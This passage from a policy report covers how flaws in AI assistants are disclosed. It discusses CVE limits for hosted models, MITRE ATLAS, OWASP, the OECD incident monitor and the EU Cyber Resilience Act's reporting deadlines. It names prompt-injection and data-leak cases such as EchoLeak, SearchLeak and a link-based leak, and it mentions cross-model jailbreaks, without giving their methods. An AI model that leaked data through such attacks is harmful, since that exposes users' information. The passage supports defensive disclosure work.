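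This system struggles with the number of new flaws. Between January and October 2026, organisations published 89,749 CVE records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. A company can't examine each one by hand, so it relies on precise information about products and versions.

Version information is often missing or meaningless for a hosted model. The provider may change the model or its filters without changing the name, and customers can't check which version answered them. A record that reads "Microsoft has fixed this" gives another company almost no help in finding the same flaw in its own assistant. A jailbreak strategy that works on five companies' models doesn't fit into a record for one product.

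Other shared resources describe attacks more generally:

- **MITRE ATLAS** sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal and technique, and links them to mitigations and case studies. The cases include Greshake's attack on Bing Chat. A security team can use it to plan tests, but it doesn't alert the team that a particular product needs an update.
- **OWASP's guidance** reaches developers who would never read a research paper, but a list that OWASP revises only every year or two can't serve as a warning system.
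- **The OECD's AI incident monitor** collects events from news coverage. Its entry on Grok (OECD, 2026) calls the flaw unpatched, in a summary that AI generated. If xAI later fixed the flaw without announcing it, news coverage might never show this.

Even a detailed public account may fail to reach the right people or to persuade them to act. Claude still had the leak through links six months after Radware described it in ChatGPT. A direct warning to other providers, like the one Carlini and colleagues sent, takes only a few emails and doesn't depend on someone noticing a blog post. It would work better if the provider that fixed the flaw also explained the fix, which Microsoft didn't do for SearchLeak or CoSnitch.

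### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) makes some reports compulsory from 11 September 2026. It covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. If a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must notify the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on this schedule:

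| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
| Within 72 hours of learning of it | General information about the product, the exploit and any measures taken |
| Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | A final report on the vulnerability, its severity and the remedy |

The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. Severe security incidents have similar first deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

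Active exploitation means that a malicious person has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A researcher's private demonstration doesn't count, so the duty wouldn't have applied to EchoLeak or SearchLeak if, as Microsoft says, nobody exploited them. It also wouldn't force a company to answer a report like Adversa AI's unless the company had reliable evidence of a real attack. The notifications go to authorities, so they don't automatically lead to a public advisory.

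How far the Act covers AI assistants depends on how companies supply them. A desktop or phone app is a product under the Act, and so are the provider's servers if the app needs them to work. The Act probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people reach only through a website. A company that builds a free library into a product it sells has a manufacturer's duties, but volunteers who publish the library outside any commercial activity don't. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability when it only makes a model produce forbidden text.

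The Act's wider requirements begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a contact address for reports and a policy on coordinated disclosure, which many of the AI companies in the Edinburgh study lacked. They will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, though they may delay this in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update.
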